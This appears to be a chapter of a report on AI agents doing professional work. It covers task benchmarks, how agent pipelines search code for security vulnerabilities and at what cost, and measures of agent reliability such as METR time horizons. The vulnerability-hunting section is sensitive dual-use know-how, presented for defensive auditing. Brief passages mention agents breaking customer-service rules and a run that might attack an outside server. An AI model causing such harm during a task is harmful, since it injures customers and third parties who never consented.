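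A score of 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits as minimally sufficient. An 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. The models scored at least 7 on 60% of the examples, at least 8 on 49.7%, and 9 on 27%. These averages include small and older models. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models available scored at least 7 on 60% of examples in the second quarter of 2024 and on more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

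Longer tasks were only slightly harder. Mertens and colleagues fitted this relationship:

log-odds of success = α − 0.27 × log₁₀(task duration)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, the log-odds are their natural logarithm, and α sets the overall level. A task ten times as long has about 0.76 times the odds of success, so a success rate of 60% falls to about 53%. Better models raised the curve by a similar amount for short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues call this a "rising tide", in contrast to "crashing waves", in which a new model suddenly succeeds at a group of tasks that earlier models nearly always failed. Tests of software work have found that success falls much more steeply with length, so the flat curve may not apply to an audit.

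These success rates also come from unusually favourable conditions. Each model received all the relevant information in one prompt and had to write a single answer of no more than 700 words. It didn't have to open a file, find its way around a company's software or ask a colleague what a request meant. The survey therefore left out the search for information, which some workers may find the most difficult part of a task.

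The Remote Labor Index is closer to real delegation, because an agent receives a client's brief and files and has to produce finished work. When the benchmark came out, the best agent matched or beat a human professional's work on 2.5% of the projects. In the Center for AI Safety's later results, Fable 5 reached 15.8%. Some of this gain may come from the stronger scaffolds the researchers adopted and the second agent they added to criticise the first one's work. Newer models are now available, so the current figure may well be higher.

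*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), developed with more than 250 industry experts, tests agents on tasks with verifiable outcomes from 55 fields of non-physical professional work. In June 2026, agents fully completed an average of less than 1% of the hardest tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives results for 122 public tasks, and in November 2026 the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, fully completed 45.9% of them. The two results cover different sets of tasks, so comparing them does not show how much agents improved. With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4%, which suggests that it often did much of a task without getting all of it right. Such partial success may save a worker time, but someone still has to find the errors.

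Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. They expect agents with better scores to be more useful in practice, but point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so an agent could do very well on them and still be unable to take over a whole profession. In terms of the five conditions, the people who prepare a benchmark have already gathered the files and written down the context, which an employer would have to do herself.

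To study what people use agents for, Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. A typical tool searches a database or sends an email. About 67% of the tools were for software and other IT work, and servers devoted mainly to such tools received 90% of the downloads. Over the same period, the share of downloads that went to tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65%.

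Download counts are a rough measure of use. They were available for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers that supplied the tools, and Stein warns that they may mostly reflect developers trying things out. Still, the heavy use in software is what the five conditions would predict, because code is digital, tests can check a lot of it, and programmers can usually go back to an earlier version.

Mertens and colleagues forecast that by 2030, the best models could complete most of the tasks in their survey to the minimal standard 88% to 97% of the time. For work better than an average person's, they predict 78% to 91%. They assume that progress will continue at its recent pace, which they describe as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. The trend covers only about a year and a half of models, so 2030 is a long way to extend it.

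An agent that succeeds 97% of the time could still leave people a lot of work. If no checker can identify the three wrong answers in every 100, somebody may have to read all 100. An employer could accept that error rate for draft replies to customers, but probably not for alerts about break-ins.

### Work that needs a robot

In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, models had their highest success rate, 69%, in installation, maintenance and repair, and their lowest, 49.8%, in legal work. These figures don't show that models are better mechanics than lawyers, because the survey left out purely physical tasks. A model might have written instructions for mending a boiler, for example, but the survey didn't test whether it could mend one.

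Nuclear clean-up is much harder to hand over to an agent than software work. A software agent can write a plan and carry it out on the same computer. In a contaminated building, a robot has to get through the doorway, find its way around the rubble and pick up objects of unknown weight, while radiation damages its electronics. Better planning by the agent does not improve the robot's ability to grip those objects.

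Practice is also harder to get. The agent auditing the image library can crash the decoder a thousand times and start again from a fresh copy, but a contaminated room can't be copied. Engineers can build a simulation, but an old building may contain pipes that aren't on any drawing. If the robot drops a container, it may spread the contamination, and if it breaks down, people may have to go in and get it. People may also have to clean and repair the robot afterwards, which can expose them to some of the same danger.

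Removing people from danger does not always require an agent. The operator of a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot makes every decision herself from a safe distance. An agent might save her effort or let her supervise several robots, but it would improve safety mainly where remote control works badly, such as behind thick walls that block radio signals.

Agents can already control some physical equipment. Stein's categories of tools include robotic arms and laboratory machines, and he found some tools for navigating drones. But almost all the occupations for which he found no tools were ones that people don't do on a computer.

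Unlike most harmful jobs, content moderation doesn't require a robot for a model to take over some of the work. A model can spare moderators from watching videos of killings, for example. They may still have to watch the videos it can't classify, which could include some of the worst.

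## How an agent searches a codebase for vulnerabilities

Everything the agent has to read, run or crash in an audit of the image library is in one folder, so it doesn't need a robot. It can read all the files if there are only a few, but a large program is too long for that. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a summary of a report by the internet company Cloudflare, estimates that one coding agent covers less than 0.1% of a codebase before it has to condense its notes to make room for more. Developers therefore divide a large audit into stages, most of which human auditors already went through, and spread the work over many runs of a model.

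### One audit from start to finish

In most audits, a person still chooses the code before an agent searches it. Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding vulnerabilities for a living, argues in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that skilled auditors were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets such as browsers. Unglamorous software, such as the code in routers and printers, got much less attention. Agents make it cheaper to examine such software.

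The agent then decides where to start, a choice that used to depend on the auditor's experience. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Mythos Preview rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants might get a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. Agents began with the highest-rated files.

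An auditor also has to know what the software is for, and used to learn this from the documentation and the developers. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes giving this job to a model. The model divides a project into components and records what each one does, where outside data enters and what an ordinary user may do. This context matters because the same behaviour can be intended in one program and a serious flaw in another. For example, a tool for running scripts is supposed to run any script its user supplies, but an image decoder that did so would have a serious vulnerability.

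The next stage divides the code into pieces small enough to judge. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes an open-source system that does this without a language model. A conventional program lists every function and records which functions call which. It then finds the entry points, the functions that receive data from outside, and follows the calls from there. It drops every function it can't reach and packages each remaining one with the functions it depends on, usually to a depth of three calls. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the filtering reduced 15,232 functions to 390. Human auditors traced such connections by hand, with some help from search and static-analysis tools.

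Korda and Evron advertise a reduction of "up to 97%", although it ranged from 83% to 99% across their eight test projects. They did not measure how many flaws were in the code the filter dropped. If the filter fails to recognise an entry point, no later stage examines the code behind it. Most of their patterns for recognising entry points come from web frameworks, so the filter may miss more of them in a library like OpenSSL, where other programs call many functions directly.

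For each component, the agent needs a hypothesis, a guess about a flaw that is specific enough to test. A human auditor would draw on years of seeing similar mistakes. GitHub's system has a model suggest the types of flaw most likely to occur in each component. The model is told not to investigate them yet, because early versions kept starting the audit during the brainstorming. A new run, with no memory of the earlier conversation, then examines each suggestion. In this run, the model is told that the suggestion is only speculation and that finding nothing is acceptable.

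The agent tests a guess by following a piece of outside data through the program and noting every check along the way. Human researchers used to do this with a code editor and a debugger. Ptacek estimates that they spent 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on "giant, time-consuming jigsaw puzzles".

GitHub's agent found a vulnerability in Rocket.Chat, a chat program, that involved code in two files. In one file, a function started checking the user's password in the background and immediately returned a placeholder for the result. The login code, in the other file, didn't wait for the result, and the programming language treats any such placeholder as true, so the program accepted any password in one particular setup. Each file looks reasonable by itself, so finding the mistake requires remembering what the function returns while reading the code that uses it.

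The agent next tries the suspected flaw on an isolated copy of the software. Researchers used to set up that copy and write the test by hand, which could take longer than finding the flaw. OpenAnt has a model write a new test environment for each finding. The test runs in a sealed container with limited memory, one processor and 120 seconds to finish. If the test itself breaks, OpenAnt sends the error message back to the model, which can try again up to three times. Carlini and colleagues also cut their containers off from the internet so that a test could not reach anybody else's computer.

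A failed test doesn't always rule out a flaw. Some flaws appear only when two events happen at nearly the same moment, or when several services run together, and a small container may not recreate those conditions.

Many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless. An experienced colleague, or the maintainer who received the report, used to identify these. In OpenAnt, a model plays a remote attacker who has a browser but no administrator's password. It must try several approaches before rejecting a finding, and an attack counts only if it harms someone other than the attacker. This stage reduced 376 suspected flaws to 190, and the system then tested all 190 in containers.

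Cloudflare has a different model, with different instructions, review the findings, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Project Glasswing* (2026). The reviewer can't add new findings, which presumably keeps it from adding to the noise it is meant to remove. Cloudflare also asks separately whether code contains a bug and whether an outsider can reach it, because models answer each question better on its own.

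Somebody then has to merge duplicate reports. This was already a routine chore for whoever ran a project's bug tracker, and agents add to it because several of them can reach the same faulty line by different paths through the code. If three animated images crash the decoder through the same faulty multiplication, the library's owner has one flaw to fix. GitHub's researchers ran their system about twice on each of more than 40 projects. The system marked 139 of its 1,003 suggestions as vulnerabilities, and 91 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

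A vulnerability report has to let someone else find and judge the flaw. GitHub's instructions require the file, the line number, a realistic scenario and an explanation of what an attacker would gain. People still do much of the work at this stage. GitHub's researchers inspected all 91 findings by hand and reported 19, mainly because many of the others had little impact. Outside security firms reproduce many of Anthropic's findings, reassess their severity and write the reports, but Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this check (Anthropic, 2026).

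The last stage is writing a patch, which was traditionally the maintainer's job. For the image library, an agent could correct the size calculation, rebuild the library, and rerun the normal tests and the images that caused crashes. The patch may still be wrong. When Cloudflare let an AI coding assistant patch the company's own bugs, some of the patches fixed the original bug but broke something else. OpenAnt doesn't attempt this stage.

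### Many runs from different files

The simplest design leaves out most of these stages. Ptacek describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used a short script to start a new agent run for every source file in a project. Each run received the same request to look for a vulnerability, with a different file as its starting point. Further runs then tried to verify the resulting reports one at a time. Ptacek gives the success rate as "almost 100%", but his account of the process came from Carlini, so this is effectively the developer's own claim.

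The repetition is useful because a language model's output is partly random. Two runs with the same instructions can follow different clues, and starting them from different files makes this more likely. GitHub's researchers say a second run on the same code can produce entirely different results, and they recommend trying a different model for the second run.

Ptacek had imagined that agents would need fuzzers, code indexers and other specialised tools, but Carlini got his results without building any of them into the process. A friend of Ptacek's at a large vendor still expected the best results to come from people who can combine agents with program analysis.

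Carlini and colleagues used nearly the same method with Mythos Preview, adding the file ratings and a final agent that filtered out trivial bugs. One bug it found shows how reading code can add to random testing. FFmpeg, a program that many online services use to process video, divides each frame into numbered slices. For each small block of the picture, it records the slice number in a table whose entries can hold values up to 65,535. The programmers used 65,535 to mean "no slice yet", but put no limit on the number of slices. If a frame has enough slices, one gets the number 65,535, and the decoder treats an empty position as part of the picture and writes outside its memory.

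Ordinary videos contain only a handful of slices per frame, so a fuzzer that makes random changes to videos is unlikely to trigger the flaw. A reader of the code can find it by noticing both the table's limit and the unlimited counter. The flaw had been in FFmpeg for 16 years despite extensive fuzzing. Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical, because an attacker would probably struggle to do more than crash the program.

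### Staged pipelines

Other teams put more of the structure into the scaffold. *TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Singapore Management University and Singapore's government technology agency. The team reports that it first trained a single model to do the whole job. That model found a reasonable share of the flaws but raised too many false alarms to manage, so the team divided the work among separate modules.

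TitanCA examines code as developers submit it. It compares each function with a database of known vulnerable ones, and a language model judges whether any resemblance is more than superficial. If so, the system flags the function immediately. Otherwise, a model trained to explain its judgements estimates the probability that the function is vulnerable. Functions above a chosen threshold go to a mock trial, where one agent argues that the code is vulnerable, another defends it as its author, a third summarises the dispute and a fourth gives a verdict. When the system is used within an organisation, another module learns from the false alarms it raised there.

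The mock trial requires several model calls for each function. Zhang and colleagues originally ran it alongside the cheaper filter, and their cost per function fell substantially when they put the filter first. OpenAnt also saves money this way, by using a conventional program to discard most of the code before any model reads it.

By March 2026, TitanCA had analysed code from more than 127,000 projects. Maintainers had fixed 203 of the vulnerabilities it found, and 118 had CVE records. The team reported these totals itself, but anyone can look up the CVE records. This version of TitanCA examined one function at a time, so it might well have missed the Rocket.Chat flaw, which depends on code in two files.

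*Project Glasswing* describes Cloudflare's pipeline, which has eight stages and runs about 50 agents at once during the search. One stage sends agents back to code that earlier runs covered too thinly. Another checks whether outside data can reach a flaw through code in a different repository. The pipeline reflects four lessons from Cloudflare's tests, including that splitting the search into many narrow tasks works better than having one agent search exhaustively.

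Carlini's script follows some of the same advice, even though it seems to work without all this structure. It gives each run a narrow starting point and uses a separate run to check the result. The approaches differ mostly in how much code they filter out beforehand. A pipeline that discards code cheaply can cover more projects for the same money, whereas a capable model with access to the whole project can follow a connection that the filter's designers didn't anticipate.

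Both the model and the scaffold affect the results. Carlini and colleagues ran several Claude models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, more than twice as many as either of two earlier models. Cloudflare, by contrast, reported that other leading models in its pipeline found "a fair number" of the same bugs as Mythos Preview, and fell short mainly when they had to combine several minor flaws into a serious one. These are the companies' own tests, and neither compared Carlini's method with a long pipeline on the same code and the same model, so it is hard to say how much of any system's success comes from its design.

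### Adding older analysis tools

*Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues, November 2026) gives some support to Ptacek's sceptical friend. It combines an agent with symbolic execution, a method researchers have long used to analyse programs. Symbolic execution runs code on algebraic symbols instead of particular values. At each branch, it records the condition that sends the program one way or the other. A program called a solver then searches for an actual value that satisfies those conditions and makes the code break a rule.

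Suppose a function subtracts a discount from a subtotal and should never return a negative balance. A tester might try a few ordinary discounts and see nothing wrong. Symbolic execution treats both amounts as unknowns, and the solver can show that any discount larger than the subtotal breaks the rule, unless an earlier check excludes such discounts.

Two tedious jobs have kept this method out of most large web applications. Somebody has to write contracts, which are rules for what each function requires and should return, and build an imitation of the database, because the symbols can't pass through a real one. Granberry and colleagues gave both jobs to Claude Opus 5.5. The agent inferred what the programmer intended from each function and its surroundings, and built a stand-in for the database that followed the real one's restrictions.

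A test of this approach used 11 popular open-source web applications with about 1.16 million lines of Python. The symbolic tool, CrossHair, could run only 4.5% of the 5,406 selected functions by itself. It could run 29.5% with the applications' normal start-up code and 81% with the agent's stand-ins.

Most of the broken rules that CrossHair found were false alarms, often because the imitation database had returned something the real one never would. A separate agent therefore reviewed each finding, and another wrote a test against the unmodified application. The whole process found 1,050 bugs that such a test could reproduce. CrossHair found 221 of them, and the agent had noticed the other 829 while writing contracts.

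For comparison, Granberry and colleagues had the same model inspect the same files directly. It looked separately for logic errors, edge cases, data problems and poor error handling, and another agent screened the results. Direct inspection found 1,824 bugs but missed 312 that the symbolic process found, including a third of the 221 bugs found with CrossHair. Using both methods found 17% more bugs than direct inspection alone.

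The bugs that only CrossHair found tended to involve harmless-looking inputs, such as an empty list or an unusual character. In the chat program Zulip, a very long password caused a server error because an outside library had its own length limit. A person or a model reading the password function could easily overlook that limit, but CrossHair's solver was not biased toward passwords of normal length.

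The comparison slightly favors direct inspection, because when both methods reported a bug in the same function, Granberry and colleagues credited both without checking that it was the same bug. They also looked for bugs in general, and rated 689 of the 1,050 as low severity and only one as critical. No maintainer reviewed the reports. For a vulnerability audit, the results suggest starting with direct inspection and adding a solver where unusual inputs could cause serious damage, but the best balance between the two methods might be different for security flaws in, say, C libraries.

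GitHub's researchers also propose giving the model access to a fuzzer, an older tool that they suspect is better than their system at finding memory errors. Only three of the system's 1,003 suggestions concerned such errors, partly because the researchers mostly audited programs in languages that prevent them.

### What the search costs

Few developers publish both a bill and a count of findings. The last column below divides one by the other.

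| Audit | Cost of running the models | Result | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD with Mythos Preview, 1,000 runs (Carlini and colleagues) | Under $20,000 | One serious flaw and several dozen other findings | Probably a few hundred dollars |
| Eight projects with OpenAnt (Korda and Evron) | $1,461 | 144 flaws reproduced in a container | About $10 |
| Eleven web applications with symbolic execution (Granberry and colleagues) | At least $2,821 | 1,050 reproduced bugs | At least $2.70 |
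| The same applications by direct inspection (Granberry and colleagues) | About $1,637 | 1,824 bugs | About $0.90 |

Costs depend partly on the software being searched, so the cheapest rows do not show which method is best. People had already removed most of the easy bugs from OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, while the web applications yielded many minor ones. OpenAnt's costs vary for the same reason. It spent $443 on OpenSSL and reproduced one flaw, but spent $229 on Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, and reproduced 64, at less than $4 each. OpenAnt's own later stages are also the only check that these flaws are real.

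Carlini and colleagues point out that the run that found OpenBSD's most serious flaw cost less than $50. That figure understates the cost of finding the flaw, because nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand runs would find it. The table also leaves out the wages of the people who built the systems and checked the results. When the search costs a few dollars per finding, an hour of an expert's checking could easily cost more.

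### What the systems have shown since 2024

Fully automatic vulnerability hunting is older than language models. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a competition called the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs found and exploited flaws without human help. The programs worked on compiled software and used techniques such as fuzzing. Korda and Evron cite the competition as having shown that fully automatic pipelines were possible.

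In 2024, language models mostly performed single steps in processes that people had designed, such as writing the small programs that fuzzers need or drafting a fix for a scanner's warning. Google then reported that its agent Big Sleep had found zero-days in real software. Lbath and colleagues cite Big Sleep among the first agents able to plan a whole search (A3 on their scale). The discovery was Google's own claim, but it showed that a model could find a new flaw in code that people used, rather than repeat a known one from its training data.

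DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge took this further in 2025 by requiring competing systems to patch flaws in open-source projects as well as find them. The organisers had planted vulnerabilities in the projects, which let them score the entrants, so Lbath and colleagues treat results on those flaws as benchmark evidence. Finding a planted flaw doesn't necessarily show that a system can find an unknown one, though competitors were also finding and patching real flaws by then.

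On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL announced twelve new vulnerabilities, all of which the security company AISLE had reported. Three had entered the code between 1998 and 2000 and remained there despite more than two decades of heavy auditing and fuzzing. The OpenSSL developers also accepted AISLE's patches for five of the twelve. Fort (2026), in *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*, attributes the original discovery of all twelve to AISLE's AI system.

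Fort founded AISLE, so he has an interest in the story. OpenSSL's chief technology officer publicly confirmed that AISLE disclosed the twelve flaws and praised the reports. This is good evidence that the findings were real and useful, but a maintainer sees only the finished report and can't tell from it how much of the work the system did alone. Fort gives few details of the method.

A few days after that release, Anthropic announced more than 500 vulnerabilities found with Claude Opus 4.6, and Fort complained that the company gave little detail about their severity. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, and said that the model made almost all of its findings without human help after the first instruction.

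The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's networking code that let a remote attacker crash a machine. The code checked the end of a range of numbers but not its beginning, which was normally harmless. Elsewhere, it relied on two conditions never being true at once. An extreme enough starting number made the comparison wrap round, so both conditions appeared true. To find the flaw, the agent had to recognise that the missing check, though it looked harmless, could break an assumption elsewhere in the code.

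At first, Anthropic could describe only a few of the flaws it had found, because more than 99% of them were still unfixed. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the others, so that people could later confirm that it had not invented or changed the details. Outside firms have since reviewed thousands of its findings and judged most of them real. Other claims still depend on company reports. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for instance, reports that about 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws with Mythos Preview.

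By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software and reported 5,087 to maintainers. These totals cover all its Claude models, not just Mythos Preview. The company says human review limits how quickly it can report the rest. It has also released Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, which became available through its Claude Security product in August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

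### When agents reached each level

Lbath and colleagues tried to date when agents stopped needing help with each part of the job, which is hard to tell from individual announcements. The table shows when published evidence first showed an agent working unattended, which they call level A4. "Capable" means that most of the agent's results were correct. "Expert" means that its results were correct about as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time where no expert rate existed.

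| Task | Capable at A4 | Expert at A4 | Open-weight models at A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a vulnerability | June 2025 | August 2025 | Capable in April 2026, expert in October 2026 |
| Confirming a vulnerability | June 2025 | August 2025 | Capable in April 2026, expert in October 2026 |
| Writing a patch | October 2025 | September 2026 | Capable from August 2026, but only by inference |
| Checking a patch | October 2025 | September 2026 | Only on a benchmark, in October 2026 |

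The June 2025 date comes from XBOW, an agent that submitted reports to companies' bug-bounty programmes. The evidence for patching includes Google's CodeMender, which had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, and two other agents whose fixes maintainers accepted. Unaided discovery and patching therefore came before Mythos Preview. In May 2026, Mythos Preview added expert-level accuracy on code that people and fuzzers had already examined for years.

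Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. In April 2026, Google's Chrome team confirmed vulnerabilities reported by an agent that used one, Kimi K2.5. Small projects and attackers can both use such a model without joining a company's partner programme. Lbath and colleagues estimate that the first open-weight system capable of finding vulnerabilities came 9.9 months after the first capable system of any kind. The estimate ranges from 7.8 to 15.9 months if they leave out the earliest source at either end.

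The map has a few weaknesses. AI agents did most of the reading and scoring of more than 50,000 collected sources. In an early check, two of its authors scored 16 parts of the map themselves and agreed with the agents on only 10. They clarified the rules, had the agents score everything again and then reviewed every entry by hand. In that review, they agreed with the agents on the autonomy level of 90% of the entries they kept.

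The dates also depend on what developers choose to publish. A private system may have reached a level earlier, and the date for expert patching is late probably because people rarely report whether patches are correct. Independent parties have verified the strongest results for finding and confirming flaws. The evidence on patching consists of reports with details that others can check. Most of the evidence that agents can check patches comes from the companies that built the agents.

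## Reliability over long tasks and repeated attempts

Lbath and colleagues count a system as capable once most of what it delivers is correct. Anyone who plans to depend on it also needs to know how consistent it is and how much harm its failures can do. An agent that is right on average may fail tomorrow at a task it completed today, and a failure may waste ten minutes or wipe a database.

### Average success, consistency and severity

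*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. It divides reliability into four parts and measures each separately from average success. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it still succeeds after someone rewords the instructions or a tool breaks. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows.

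Two hypothetical agents each average 60% success on 100 tasks but differ in consistency. The steady agent solves the same 60 tasks every time, while the erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each task on every attempt. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on one task. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.04. With three attempts at each task, the erratic agent solves about 94% of tasks at least once but only about 22% all three times. The steady agent stays at 60% on both measures, so which agent is better depends on whether the job needs one success or success every time.

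Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research-assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service conversations. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's output where they could, but results still varied between runs. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

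The newer models' confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on the research tasks, it was no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and in some of the latest models it was worse. These scores suggest that an owner who can't check everything would miss many failures if she checked only the results the agent was least sure of. The evidence comes from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, so other agents may do better.

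The severity of failures should be measured separately because an average can hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says that agents commonly have mostly benign failures and a few catastrophic ones. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall score. In the airline conversations, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. As judged by a language model, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones and rarely broke a serious one.

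### Chains of steps and repeated attempts

Suppose an agent has the same chance of success, p, at each of n steps or attempts, and no result affects another. The table gives the chance of overall success.

| What has to happen | Formula | Example | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step succeeds | pⁿ | 50 steps at 99% | 61% |
| Every step succeeds | pⁿ | 50 steps at 95% | 8% |
| At least one attempt succeeds, and a checker recognises it | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | 60 runs at 5% | 95% |
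| Every run succeeds | pⁿ | 8 runs at 90% | 43% |

To run a payroll, an agent has to read the timesheets, apply the right tax codes, add the overtime and send the payments, and one wrong step gives somebody the wrong wage. If there are 50 steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole payroll is right only 61% of the time. To reach 90%, each step would have to work about 99.8% of the time. Payroll also has to be run every month, and an agent that gets a month's payroll right 90% of the time has a 43% chance of getting eight months in a row right.

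In bug hunting, one successful run can be enough. If each run on the image library has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, 60 runs have about a 95% chance of finding it. Each run works on its own copy of the code, so a failed run wastes little more than computer time. Carlini and colleagues relied on the same arithmetic when they did a thousand runs on OpenBSD.

Repeated attempts help only if a checker, such as a test that reproduces a crash, can pick out the successful run. Suppose the checker accepts every real finding but also one in 20 failed runs. If about three of 60 runs find the flaw, about three of the other 57 would also pass, so about half of the accepted reports would be false.

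A checker could make payroll safer too. For example, two agents could prepare it separately, and a person could investigate every difference before anyone was paid. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents should be more reliable the more autonomy they have. They write that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

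Even in bug hunting, only the search itself tolerates failure this well. A run that attacks a stranger's server does harm even if the other 59 stay inside their copies.

### When failures share a cause

These formulas assume that results are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the odds of another, but the steps of a task rarely are. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes how an agent can misunderstand an instruction at the start and carry the mistake through every later step, with nothing visibly wrong until the end. Agents can also recover from mistakes, so a failed step doesn't always end the task. Multiplying the steps' success rates may therefore give an estimate for the whole task that is too high or too low.

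Whole attempts can also fail together. Suppose an agent finds an average of 5% of the flaws in a test collection on each run. If it has an independent 5% chance of finding each flaw on every run, 60 runs would find about 95% of them. If it finds the same 5% every time, 60 runs would find no more than the first one did.

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes cases of both kinds. The two security companies built ten websites with flaws modelled on real incidents and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them. One site had left its "uploads" folder open to the public. The agents wrote their own lists of folder names to try, and a run succeeded only if its list happened to include "uploads". On this site and two others, agents succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success in five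 attempts would be between 83% and 99%.

At another site, the way in was to use login details left in the history of a public code repository. No model looked there in any run. Repeating the same attempt probably would not have helped, but a person might have helped by adding one sentence about public repositories.

Failures also cluster in a much larger set of runs. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, usually runs each model several times on each of its tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that in 83% of these sets of runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Extra attempts at these tasks therefore help less than the formula suggests. This is a good reason to vary the attempts, and GitHub's researchers recommend using a different model for the second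 run.

When every run has to succeed, the odds are better if failures share a cause. Eight runs that each succeed 90% of the time have a 43% chance of all succeeding if they are independent, but a 90% chance if they always succeed or fail together. Failures with a shared cause can also be easier to trace. If a payroll agent underpays everyone who changes jobs in the middle of a month, the mistake is serious, but once somebody notices it, the company knows which payslips to check.

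### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a single number, the time horizon, to summarize how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is expected to succeed with a given probability. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours, though the agent itself may take much more or less time.

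To estimate it, METR collects software tasks and either times skilled people on them or estimates how long they would take. It then runs the agent on every task, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve to the success rates:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives a success probability of one half. METR can read the 80% horizon off the same curve.

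A 50% horizon is more useful as a measurement than as a standard for most jobs. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliable performance. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones, but it had too few tasks to measure 95% horizons with any confidence.

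The tasks also favour agents in some ways. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points to differences from real work that METR itself lists, including that a computer can score every task automatically and that very few tasks punish a mistake. An agent that sends a wrong payment and then corrects it could still pass such a test, although the same mistake may have consequences in a real job.

Task difficulty also rises unevenly with the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. An agent can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

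### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggests that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, so that each extra minute of human time adds the same risk. Success then decays like a radioactive element:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

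The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life, so its chance of success is 80% on tasks of length t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. The chain of steps in the table follows the same pattern. With a 99% success rate at each step, the chance of finishing falls to 80% after about 22 steps and to 50% after about 69.

Claude Opus 4.5 is a good test of Ord's model. On METR's original set of tasks, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. From that, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes.

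Part of the gap may be noise, because the estimate for any one model depends on a small number of long tasks. The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found could add to this noise. If tasks of 5 and 25 minutes are almost equally hard, a small change in the success rate could move the 80% horizon a long way.

The failure rate may instead fall as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a number k to Ord's model. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, which persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

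Ord puts k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. On a Weibull curve, the 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/k) times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, a k of 0.6 would give about 44 minutes, which is still longer than 27 minutes but much closer than 93. A k of about 0.48 would give 27 minutes. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k, more like a human's, and was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate was close to those for other agents.

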